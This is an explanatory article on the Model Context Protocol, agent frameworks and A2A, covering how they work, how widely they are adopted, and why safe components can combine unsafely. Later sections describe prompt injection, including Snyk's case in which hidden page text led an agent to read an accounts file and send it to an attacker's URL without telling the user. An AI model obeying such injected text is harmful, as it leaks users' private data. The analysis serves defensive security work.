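# Agent orchestration frameworks and the Model Context Protocol in production: why combinations of components need safety testing

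## What are MCP and agent orchestration frameworks, and how do they work together?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools and data sources. An agent orchestration framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, is a software library that arranges models, tools and agents into a workflow and passes state between them. Developers use both to build AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses a series of actions toward a goal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024. The fifth release of the specification went live on 28 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

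An agent of this kind usually contains parts from several suppliers. One company trains the model, another writes the application around it, and developers neither company knows may have written the programs that access the web or the file system. Each supplier can check its own part, but these checks don't establish that the assembled agent is safe, because that depends largely on how the parts exchange text.

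### What the protocol standardises

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or a network connection itself. To act, it writes a structured request containing the name of a function and values for its parameters. An ordinary program outside the model then runs the function and adds the output to the model's next input.

Before MCP, developers tended to write a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a service. Ten applications and fifty services could need up to 500 connectors. With MCP, each application and each service implements the shared protocol once, for a total of 60 implementations.

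Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the participants in MCP. The **host** is the application that runs the model, holds its context and connects to MCP servers. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are hosts. An **MCP server** is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to a host, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. The host contains a separate **client** for each server, whose only job is to maintain the connection to that server. A **tool** is a function that the host can call at the model's request, and the model's only information about it is a text description. The **context** is all the text the model uses to choose its next action: the user's request, the host's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls.

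Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the context. It also states that a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement ("MUST"), so a host that has reasons to run calls without asking anyone can still comply.

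Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not have access to the whole conversation or to the inside of another server. The host keeps the full history and controls anything that passes between servers. But MCP does not specify how the host uses its model or manages the context. Servers are therefore separated at their connections but not inside the host, where the output of every server goes into the same context.

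### One request from start to finish

An assistant might have two servers, one that fetches web pages and one that reads files in a folder on the user's computer. The user asks it to compare the prices on a supplier's web page with the notes in `suppliers.txt` and write a short summary.

The host first sends each server a `tools/list` request. It merges the replies into a single registry and puts the entries where the model can read them. In shortened form the registry looks like this:

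```json
[
  { "name": "fetch",
    "description": "Fetches a URL from the internet and extracts its contents as markdown.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "url": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["url"] } },
  { "name": "read_file",
    "description": "Returns the text of one file in the project folder.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
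      "required": ["path"] } }
]
```

The `fetch` entry follows Anthropic's *Fetch MCP Server* (2025), a program that downloads a page and converts it to markdown, a lightly formatted plain text. The `read_file` entry is illustrative. Both the model and the software use `inputSchema` to determine which parameters a call needs. Tool names must be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification leaves it to the host to tell them apart, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier.

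The model now reads the user's request together with the two descriptions and produces a request for `fetch`. The host intercepts it, finds the client that belongs to the right server, and sends a `tools/call` message (a real call carries the page's actual address):

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch",
    "arguments": { "url": "PRICE_PAGE_ADDRESS" } } }
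```

This message uses JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for requests and replies between programs. The `id` lets the client match a reply to its request. The server downloads the page and returns its text in a field named `content`. The host then appends the text to the conversation and runs the model again. If the server has cut off a long page, the model can call `fetch` again with a higher starting position to read the next part.

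With the prices in its context, the model calls `read_file` with the path `suppliers.txt`. The host routes the call to the file-reading server, and the notes enter the context in the same way. If the model had mistyped the path, the server would have returned a result with an error flag and an explanation. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts should show the model such explanations so it can correct the call and retry. Finally, the model writes the summary without calling another tool, and the host displays it to the user.

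| Moment | Web-fetching server has received | File-reading server has received | Model's context holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After `tools/list` | A request for its tools | A request for its tools | User's request, both tool descriptions |
| After `fetch` | The page's address | Nothing more | The above and the text of the web page |
| After `read_file` | Nothing more | The file's path | The above and the user's notes |
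| At the end | Nothing more | Nothing more | The above and the summary |

Neither server receives the user's original request or the other server's output. But the model's context contains both a stranger's web page and the user's private notes, and the model can call tools that act on the user's behalf at any point.

The specification recommends checks along this path. Clients should show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, to prevent accidental or malicious leaks of private data, and should validate results before the model reads them. A server may also publish a schema for its output, and the client can check each result against it. This check is fairly informative for a weather reading with numbers for temperature and humidity, but for a web page it can confirm little more than that the result is text.

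### What the July 2026 revision changed

Under the previous version of the specification, dated 25 November 2025, a client that wanted to call a tool over the internet first had to send an `initialize` message. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client then had to include in every later request. A service that ran on several machines had to either send each client's requests to the machine that held its session or share a store of sessions among all the machines.

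The current version removes both the handshake and the session, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) sets out. Each request now describes itself. The call from the example, sent to a remote server, looks like this in full:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: fetch

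{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch",
    "arguments": { "url": "PRICE_PAGE_ADDRESS" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "summary-assistant", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {} } } }
```

The `_meta` block holds the protocol version and the client's identity and supported features, which the client and server used to settle once, in the handshake. Any copy of the server can therefore answer the request without having received an earlier one. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's features in advance, but this is optional.

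The lines above the body are HTTP headers, which machines along the route can read without reading the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires `Mcp-Method` on every request and `Mcp-Name` on requests that call a tool, read a resource or get a prompt template. A gateway, meaning a service between hosts and MCP servers that authenticates, filters and logs calls, can therefore use the header alone to permit `fetch` and block another tool. Because a client could put a harmless name in the header and a different one in the body, servers must reject any request in which the two differ. The proposal behind the rule, Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, gives the example of a gateway that routes by the header while the server executes the body.

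Operators of the two-server assistant gain only partial visibility. The file-reading server runs on the user's machine and exchanges messages through a local process's standard input and output, which have no HTTP headers, so a network gateway can detect the `fetch` call but not the `read_file` call. Even for `fetch`, the header contains the tool's name but nothing about the page that came back. The revision also standardises the labels operators can use to trace a request across programs. Model Context Protocol describes how one trace can follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls in turn, if the software at each stage records it.

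Servers that need memory between calls now have to make it explicit. For example, a shopping server returns a basket number in a tool result, and the model passes that number back as an argument in the next call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can reason about the number and carry it from one tool to another. However, the service works correctly only if the model copies the identifier accurately. The specification also calls for servers that require authentication to check the caller's permission on every call instead of trusting the identifier.

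Several smaller changes alter the traffic too:

- A server that needs something from the user in the middle of a call, such as a confirmation, no longer holds a connection open. It returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.
- Tool lists carry an expiry time, so a host can reuse a stored list instead of asking again before each task. A server may still change its tools, and it can notify those clients that have subscribed to such changes.
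- The revision deprecates "roots", the feature through which a client could tell a server which folders were relevant. Developers should now pass folders as tool parameters or set them in the server's own configuration, as a comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

Deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months, so hosts and servers that use them will coexist for a while with ones that don't. The maintainers aim to publish the next revision on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026).

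### How the frameworks arrange work

The assistant above needs only one model, which reads its context, calls a tool, and repeats. Developers use an orchestration framework when they want to set the order of the steps in advance, split a job among several agents, or pause for a person's approval. The framework's code then does much of the host's work. It connects to the MCP servers, directly or through an adapter, and determines which text goes into each model's context, for which MCP has no rules.

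In LangGraph, the developer defines a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call or a tool call, and each edge is a permitted move from one step to the next. The nodes share a state, which is a record with named fields that each node can read and update. A LangGraph version of the assistant could have one node that fetches the page, one that reads the notes and one that writes the summary, with fields for the page, the notes and the result. A conditional edge might send the run back to the first node if the page came back empty. The developer has fixed the order of the tool calls, and text on the web page can't change it. Many developers instead give a single node a model with a set of tools and let it call them in a loop, in which case the graph constrains very little of what happens inside that node.

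In CrewAI, the developer defines agents, each with a role and a goal in plain language, and a list of tasks. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program that extracts workflow graphs from framework code, notes that CrewAI leaves the graph implicit. A setting determines its shape. In a sequential process the tasks run in their listed order, and in a hierarchical one a manager agent assigns them. A task can also name earlier tasks whose output it needs. Here a "web researcher" might hold the `fetch` tool and an "analyst" the `read_file` tool. The analyst would see only the researcher's account of the web page, not the page itself.

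AutoGen treats the work as a conversation. Agents take turns in a group chat and read one another's messages. Either the turns follow a fixed rotation or a model selects the next speaker. If the agent with `fetch` quotes a paragraph from the page, every other agent in the chat has that paragraph in its context. When a model selects the speaker, the order of steps is unknown until the run, so the system is harder to reason about in advance than one whose steps are defined in a graph.

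Microsoft presents its Agent Framework as the direct successor to AutoGen and to Semantic Kernel, an earlier Microsoft library. Its two main parts are agents, which use a model to process input and can call MCP servers directly, and workflows, which are graphs that connect agents and ordinary functions. Workflows check that each step receives the right type of data, save checkpoints from which a run can resume, and can stop for a human decision. The type check catches a step that passes a number where the next one needs a document, but it doesn't check what the document contains.

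These designs are similar enough in structure that Xavier and colleagues could translate workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit into one graph model. Its nodes include tool calls, model calls, routers and human reviews, and its edges can be direct, conditional, parallel or looping. The translation preserves which steps can follow which, but not the text passed between them, and Xavier and colleagues explicitly say that their method can't verify the content of model output.

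### Where the Agent-to-Agent protocol fits

A framework coordinates agents that one developer has assembled. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for agents that belong to different organisations or run on different software. It lets agents describe themselves to each other and delegate tasks, often along with some of their own authority. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and later that year transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

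An A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a document that lists its skills and the address where it accepts work. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, tracks its status and receives the finished output. The assistant in the example could send the price research to a purchasing agent at another firm and do only the file reading itself. That remote agent may well use its own MCP servers, which the assistant cannot inspect.

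MCP and A2A overlap in practice, although MCP is usually described as connecting an agent to tools and A2A as connecting an agent to other agents. A developer can wrap a whole agent as a single MCP tool. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes an official MCP extension, Tasks, that lets a server answer a call with a reference to long-running work, which the client checks on later. With either protocol, the answer reaches the calling model as more text in its context.

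### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Suppose the supplier's page includes an instruction for any AI system summarising it to describe the firm as the best value in the region. If the summary contains that judgment, which the user never asked for, the page's author has steered the assistant without access to the host, the servers or the user's account.

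Ordinary software has a fairly dependable defence against the equivalent problem. A database can receive a command with blanks in it, fix the command's structure, and only then accept the values that fill the blanks, so whatever a visitor types into a form is treated as a value, not as part of the command. A language model has no such stage. It receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the web page as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and runs the same computation over all of them. Hosts mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But no separate mechanism enforces this priority, so it depends on a learned tendency to follow the marks, which unusual wording or a long context can weaken.

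A developer also can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction that arrives through a server, because some are legitimate. For example, the model is supposed to act on the error message about a mistyped path. Tool descriptions can even override earlier instructions. On Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the description of one web-fetching tool includes a note to the model that it originally had no internet access and was advised to refuse such requests, but that the tool now changes this. The note's aim is harmless, and it probably makes the tool work better. But it comes from a third party, and the model has only the wording and surrounding context to distinguish it from a hostile message of the same form.

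In the supplier example, the damage is one flattering phrase in a summary, but the model that read the sentence also had a tool for opening the user's files.

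## How widely are they used in production?

Large companies use MCP-based agents in daily work, and use grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. It is much harder to find out what those systems look like, especially how many servers or agents each one combines. Most published figures come from organisations that make or sell the technology, and the best-known ones are counts of software downloads rather than agents in use. Assistants that can read both strangers' web pages and private files are probably common by now, but the usual adoption figures don't measure how many there are.

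### From one company's project to a shared standard

In the summer of 2024, David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, pitched the idea of an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, and the two built MCP over the next few months (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. Soria Parra said in a September 2026 talk that the models available when MCP was released could not do long tasks without a person, and that at first MCP supported little more than demonstrations (ITmedia, *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*). Coding agents became the first real use in 2025, because compilers and automated tests could catch a model's mistakes and help it correct them.

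The protocol developed as this use grew. The March 2025 specification added remote servers and authorisation, and the June 2025 version let servers request confirmation or missing details from the user. In July 2025 the maintainers wrote formal governance rules so that anyone could propose a change. A preview of the MCP Registry, a public list of servers, followed in September. By December, Anthropic's competitors had also adopted the protocol, with support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

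On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up. The fund's founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) lists two other projects: Block's open-source agent goose, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's convention for giving coding agents guidance about a project. Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined the three founders as "platinum" members, which costs $350,000 according to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025). By April 2026 the foundation had 170 member organisations, according to *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), its account of a developer conference in New York.

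The transfer changed who owns the protocol but left largely the same people running it. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) states that the governance model stays the same and the existing maintainers remain in charge. Zuplo (2026), a company that sells API management software, reported that the two lead maintainers in November 2026 were Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, whom Anthropic had hired from Microsoft to work on MCP. The core maintainers also include Nick Cooper of OpenAI. A company that builds on MCP now has less reason to fear that one competitor will make the standard proprietary. However, the foundation's role covers the standard, and individual servers still belong to whoever wrote them.

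### What the download counts cover

The most quoted measure of adoption is monthly downloads, by people or programs, of MCP software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. The published counts rise steeply, but they don't all cover the same SDKs.

| Date | Downloads per month | SDKs counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 90 million | Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |
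| December 2025 | Over 97 million | Python, TypeScript | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Over 110 million | Not stated | Agentic AI Foundation |
| July 2026 | Over 400 million | Not stated | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | "Close to half-a-billion" | TypeScript, Python, Go, C# | Model Context Protocol |
| September 2026 | Over 500 million | Not stated | ITmedia |
| November 2026 | Over 700 million | Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |

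Only the first and last rows come from the same series, which grew nearly eightfold in a year. Soria Parra and Delimarsky also report more than 4.5 billion downloads for that year, an average of about 375 million a month, which is consistent with a rise from 90 million to 700 million. Counting five SDKs instead of two probably made little difference at the start, since the five-SDK count for November 2025 is close to the two-SDK count published in December.

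Sources disagree about when downloads reached 97 million. *MCP is Growing Up* (Jones), a slide deck from the foundation, gives that figure for March 2026 and 68 million for November 2025. Downloads must have reached 97 million before March, because Anthropic had already published the figure on 9 December, as had the MCP project in its notice *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025). The maintainers' later chart also contradicts the 68 million figure.

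The timing of the growth is also odd. On these figures, downloads rose by only about 13% between December and April, then almost quadrupled by July. None of the announcements explains the jump. Part of it may come from other software that installs MCP automatically. At the New York conference, Soria Parra pointed out that OpenAI's agent SDK and LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, both install MCP as a dependency. A developer who installs either of them can add to MCP's download count without connecting to a server.

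Download counts in general have this problem. An automated build system may fetch the same package every time a programmer changes a line of code, while a program that serves thousands of people may have fetched it once, months ago. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* notes that nobody has independently verified the figure of 700 million. The maintainers say their data comes from public package registries, so an outsider could in principle repeat the count. But even an accurate count would show only that a great deal of software now contains MCP code, not how many agents run, how many people use them, or what those agents can reach.

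### Servers and tool calls

Counts of MCP servers are flawed in different ways. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. In 2026, Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reported over 21,000 servers on the directory MCP.so and over 23,000 on Glama. By December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* had 78,140 listings, nearly all from the official registry.

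A listing shows that someone published a server, not that anyone runs it. AgentMarketIndex could find install counts for only 24,806 of its listings. Those had about 99 million installs in 30 days, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of them. Even these counts are unreliable. Two of the ten, `color-space` and `e2e`, are generic packages that software unrelated to MCP also installs. Two Amazon servers further down the list have the same count, 1,289,880, so both listings probably refer to the same package, which would mean the total includes it twice. AgentMarketIndex is not an established statistical source, but it does warn that an install count is an upper limit on a server's use, and that a missing count means unknown, not zero.

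Many servers in public directories are hardly used, and the directories also leave out the servers that companies build for themselves, many of which people use daily. Soria Parra argued in New York that most of the important use happens on these internal servers, where staff connect agents to customer records, bug trackers, internal wikis and data warehouses without outsiders hearing about it. At Anthropic, he said, the most-used internal servers connect to the company's knowledge base and to Slack.

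Tool calls come closer to measuring use. ITmedia reports that Claude was making more than 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible connections as of the first quarter of 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that monthly MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level in August 2026, more than doubling in August alone. The January figure isn't available, so the August total can't be calculated. OpenAI was expanding MCP support in ChatGPT during this period, so some of the growth reflects a new feature reaching existing users.

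Calls can also rise much faster than the number of people or tasks. In the foundation's example, a user asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting. The model may check a calendar, search Slack and email, and open documents in Google Drive, which is at least four calls for one request.

Individual services report the same trend. Resend, which sends email for other companies' software, saw its monthly MCP calls double between July and August and pass one million. Railway, a hosting company, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% over the same month. The foundation chose these examples for an article that also advertises its next conference, so they are unlikely to be typical. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools to engineers, said in Model Context Protocol's July release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries on Honeycomb's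 service each month. This figure is more informative because it measures agents' share of all such queries.

Each server receives only its own requests, so Resend can count the calls to its email tool but can't tell whether the model had just read a trusted report or an untrusted web page. The figures that hosts publish don't show this either, because they add all the calls together.

### The state of the frameworks

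LangGraph and CrewAI both reached version 1.0 in October 2025. Claims about their production use come largely from the companies that develop them. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, lists Uber, LinkedIn and Klarna among its production users. CrewAI names the consultancy PwC as a customer and has claimed that a large share of Fortune 500 companies use its product. The Fortune 500 claim is hard to interpret because a company of 100,000 people could count as a user if a single team ran a trial.

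Usage figures for frameworks would miss many of the agents in production even if the figures were reliable. The survey *Measuring Agents in Production* found that most of the teams it studied in depth had built their agents without a third-party framework.

Microsoft has replaced AutoGen with Agent Framework. It released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026, six months after introducing the framework, with stable programming interfaces and a commitment to long-term support (Microsoft, 2026). AutoGen and Semantic Kernel are now in maintenance mode, which means they still receive security patches and bug fixes, but new features go into Agent Framework.

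Systems that run on AutoGen therefore keep working, and their owners have some time to decide what to do. Staying on AutoGen gets harder as the software around it changes. For example, support for the July 2026 revision of MCP would arguably be a new feature, so AutoGen may never get it. Microsoft recommends moving now and offers tools that analyse existing AutoGen code and generate a step-by-step migration plan. The new framework includes arrangements that AutoGen users know, such as group chats and handoffs between agents, so a team can usually rebuild a similar design.

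A system migrated from AutoGen can behave differently even if its design stays similar. The code that decides which messages each agent reads will have changed, and the team may add MCP servers or agents from other frameworks during the migration because the new framework makes this easy. A team that tested its AutoGen system for safety has good reason to repeat the tests after migrating.

### Three company deployments

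Pinterest has published some of the most detailed figures. It runs several MCP servers in its own cloud, including one for searching internal knowledge and others for Presto and Spark, which both work with very large data sets. ZenML's *Building a Production Model Context Protocol (MCP) Ecosystem for AI Agents* (2026) describes how employees reach the servers through internal chat, code editors and agents. The servers handled 66,000 calls a month from 844 active users, or about 78 calls per user.

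Pinterest also estimated that the tools save around 7,000 hours a month. According to passages quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026), each server's owner estimates how much time one call saves, and Pinterest multiplies that by the number of calls. The total works out to a little over six minutes per call, which is plausible for a call that replaces a manual database query, but the people who supply the estimates also built the servers. The quoted post, from March 2026, dates all of these figures to January 2025, but MCP was only two months old then, so January 2026 seems much more likely.

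Uber operates on a larger scale. Two of its staff told the New York conference that the company has more than 5,000 engineers and 10,000 internal services, and that over 1,500 agents are active each month and complete more than 60,000 runs a week. According to another article from the Agentic AI Foundation, Uber's no-code agent builder alone has thousands of active agents. One background coding agent, Minions, produces 1,800 code changes a week.

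Uber built a central gateway that automatically turns existing services into MCP tools. The software crawls internal files, and a language model writes the tool descriptions. The team that owns each service keeps control of it. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that, for many tools, a model relies on another model's summary of the code when deciding whether and how to call them. Uber examines servers from outside suppliers much more strictly than its own.

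In the same conference account, James Hood, a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services, said that Amazon has tens of thousands of people building software. Teams there create, share and install agent configurations, which bundle MCP servers with "skills", reusable instructions for kinds of task. A central registry scans these configurations for dangerous combinations of capabilities, so Amazon evidently expects its staff to combine servers in ways that need checking. The account doesn't include the number of configurations or how often the scan finds a problem.

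These are large technology companies with engineers to spare, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual. Workato, which sells integration software, is smaller, with about 1,000 employees. Nordic APIs reports that Workato's staff held 150 to 200 chats a day with Claude before the company connected read-only MCP servers, and about 1,000 a day afterwards. Nordic APIs calls this a 700% increase, but by its own figures the increase is between about 400% and 570%.

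### How many servers one system combines

Most MCP users in Zuplo's survey had between two and seven servers configured. This is the best available figure, but the evidence is thin. Zuplo questioned nearly 100 people between mid-November and mid-December 2025 and recruited them from its own network and the MCP community, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. A configured server may also sit unused for most tasks, but at that time the host usually offered the model every configured server's tools, whatever the task.

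The research firm Bloomberry analysed 1,400 servers and found that the median server had five tools, according to a summary by Nordic APIs. A user with two to seven typical servers would therefore have roughly 10 to 35 tools. Of the 4,126 tools Bloomberry examined, 52% read data, 25% wrote or changed it, and the firm could not classify the rest. Even a small set of servers will probably include tools that can change data, unless the user deliberately chooses read-only servers.

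Until recently, limited context space discouraged people from adding more servers. Soria Parra said that tool descriptions used to take up 22% of a 200,000-token context in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or about 44,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Claude Code now searches for tools and loads a description only when it is needed, so the descriptions initially take up almost no context. Claude's connector directory also grew from over 75 servers in December 2025 to over 950 in July 2026, so Zuplo's range may already be too low.

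There is no comparable figure for how many agents work together on a task. Uber's numbers count agents across the whole company. For servers, the amount to check varies widely within the range of two to seven. Two servers form one pair, while seven form 21, not counting groups of three or the order in which the model calls them.

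## Why can components that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes an attack on an assistant much like the one with a web-fetching server and a file-reading server. Snyk, which sells software security tools, built a chat agent from LibreChat, an open-source host, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The agent had two MCP servers: Anthropic's official fetch server and markdownify-mcp, a community program that converts web pages and local files to markdown.

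The user asked the agent to fetch a page that the attacker controlled. The page contained a paragraph that a browser doesn't display but the model receives with the rest of the text. This paragraph contained instructions to open a file of system accounts with the markdown server, attach the contents to a web address on the attacker's machine, and fetch that address, all without seeking approval or describing these actions to the user. The agent carried out the whole sequence, and no confirmation prompt appeared.

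### Three valid calls

None of the messages in this attack was malformed, and each server did something it was built to do.

| Step | Why it looks normal | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the attacker's page | The user asked for this page | A barrier between the page's text and the choice of later actions |
| Open the local file | The server exists to convert files | A check that the user's request needed this file |
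| Fetch an address with the file's contents in it | The server exists to fetch addresses | A limit on combining file access with network access, and separate consent for sending data out |
| Reply to the user | A short reply is ordinary output | A record that connects the three calls |

The right-hand column is based on *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses Snyk's case as its running example and also checks it with formal models. Much of the paper's discussion is about who is responsible for what. The fetch server's maintainers are responsible for network access, the markdown server's maintainers for file conversion, the host's maintainers for the choice of tools, and the user interface's designers perhaps for consent. Nobody is responsible for making sure that text from the internet doesn't cause the agent to read a local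 file and send it out.

The markdownify-mcp server was not functioning correctly, although Zheng and colleagues present this as a failure of two correctly functioning servers. Its file tool accepted any path. OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every version before 1.0.0 as vulnerable. An ordinary test of that server alone should have caught the flaw. Snyk also found that the server would fetch any address passed to it, including addresses inside a private network. So markdownify-mcp could read web pages, open local files and send requests to the internet, and the attack would probably have worked without the fetch server.

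The assistant in the running example is a clearer case. Its file-reading server opens only the project folder and has no network access. Suppose the supplier's page has a similar hidden paragraph, with instructions to send `suppliers.txt`. The file is inside the permitted folder, so the path check passes, and the model sends the notes out through `fetch`. When tested alone, the fetch server returns the right text for each address, and the file server returns files inside the folder and refuses all others. Both servers pass because neither test includes the model, which carries text from one server to the other.

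A strict tester could still fault the fetch server because, according to Zheng and colleagues, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their output and the reference software doesn't. But a filter that strips hidden paragraphs would miss the same instruction if the attacker put it in the visible text, which the server is supposed to return.

### What component tests leave open

Call the fetch server A and the file server B. Suppose the tests establish two properties:

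- **P:** A requests the address it receives, returns the text it finds there, and does nothing else.
- **Q:** B returns files from the project folder, and only to the host.

The user cares about a third property, **R**, which is that text from their files reaches only people they have chosen. A system assembled from A and B can violate R even if A satisfies P and B satisfies Q, because P doesn't restrict what the address contains and Q doesn't restrict what the host does with a file afterwards.

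R follows from P and Q only with a further premise about how the host joins the two components. For example, the premise could be that the host never puts text from a file into the arguments of `fetch` without the user's approval. If that holds and `fetch` is the only way for data to leave, R follows. But this premise is about the host and its model, and MCP leaves both largely unspecified. Many combinations satisfy R, but a developer can't identify them from the component tests.

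### Earlier forms of the problem

Computer security has dealt with cases like this for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in the compiler's home directory, which also contained the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

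Hardy notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare added the permission, and to notice this someone would have had to check every case in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority causes the program to use it on their behalf. He preferred to fix the problem by giving the compiler a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it, instead of a bare file name.

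The model in the two-server assistant is a deputy of this kind. The author of a web page can't open the user's files, but the model can, and a `tools/call` message doesn't record whether the user or the page prompted it. Adding the file server to an assistant that previously only fetched pages is like giving the compiler its licence. The fetch server's code stays the same, but the text it returns can now do more damage.

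Research on confidentiality shows that a combined system can fail to satisfy R even when every component passes a test for R itself. The question goes back to McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) and concerns a property called deducibility security in systems that handle both secret and public information. A system has this property if whatever an uncleared user sees is compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so the user can't rule any of them out. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains that two processes can each have the property while the system that joins them lacks it.

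Suppose machine A receives secret inputs and exchanges hidden messages with machine B. At a shared signal, each machine publicly outputs whether its total number of secret inputs and hidden messages, sent and received, is odd or even. If A has received three secret inputs, sent four messages to B and received two back, its total is nine, so it outputs "odd". B's total is six, so it outputs "even".

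A's announcement alone reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because an observer doesn't know how many messages A sent. B's alone reveals nothing either. But the messages between the machines appear in both totals, so they cancel when the observer compares the two. The announcements differ, so the observer learns that the number of secret inputs is odd and therefore not zero. The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its messages somewhere else, A wouldn't count them and they would no longer cancel.

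Some security properties still hold when systems are combined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one called restrictiveness, which holds for any combination of systems that each have it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compares several such properties under different ways of joining systems. Many of them hold when one system feeds the next, but they generally fail when there is feedback, where output returns as later input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a related property, is preserved if there is no feedback.

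An agent works in a feedback loop, because the result of each tool call becomes part of the model's next input. These theorems cover precisely defined machines and don't apply directly to language models. But they undermine the assumption that safe parts make a safe whole, because it fails even in much simpler, fully specified systems.

Similarly, some cryptographic protocols are secure in isolation but fail when several run at once. Ran Canetti's universal composability framework, published in 2001, addresses this problem with a stricter definition of security. A protocol that meets this definition stays secure when it runs alongside arbitrary other protocols.

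Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of the whole system and argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software registered the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

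### Willison's three-part condition

An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Anyone can check a list of tools for this combination.

The two-server assistant has all three parts with only two tools. `read_file` provides the private data. `fetch` provides the untrusted content and can also send data out, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. This second role is easy to overlook, since `fetch` appears only to read.

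Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that MCP makes such combinations likely because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed nearly all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But when users assemble their own set of tools, no vendor can do this for them. A single server can also have all the capabilities a leak requires. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues written by strangers, access private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request.

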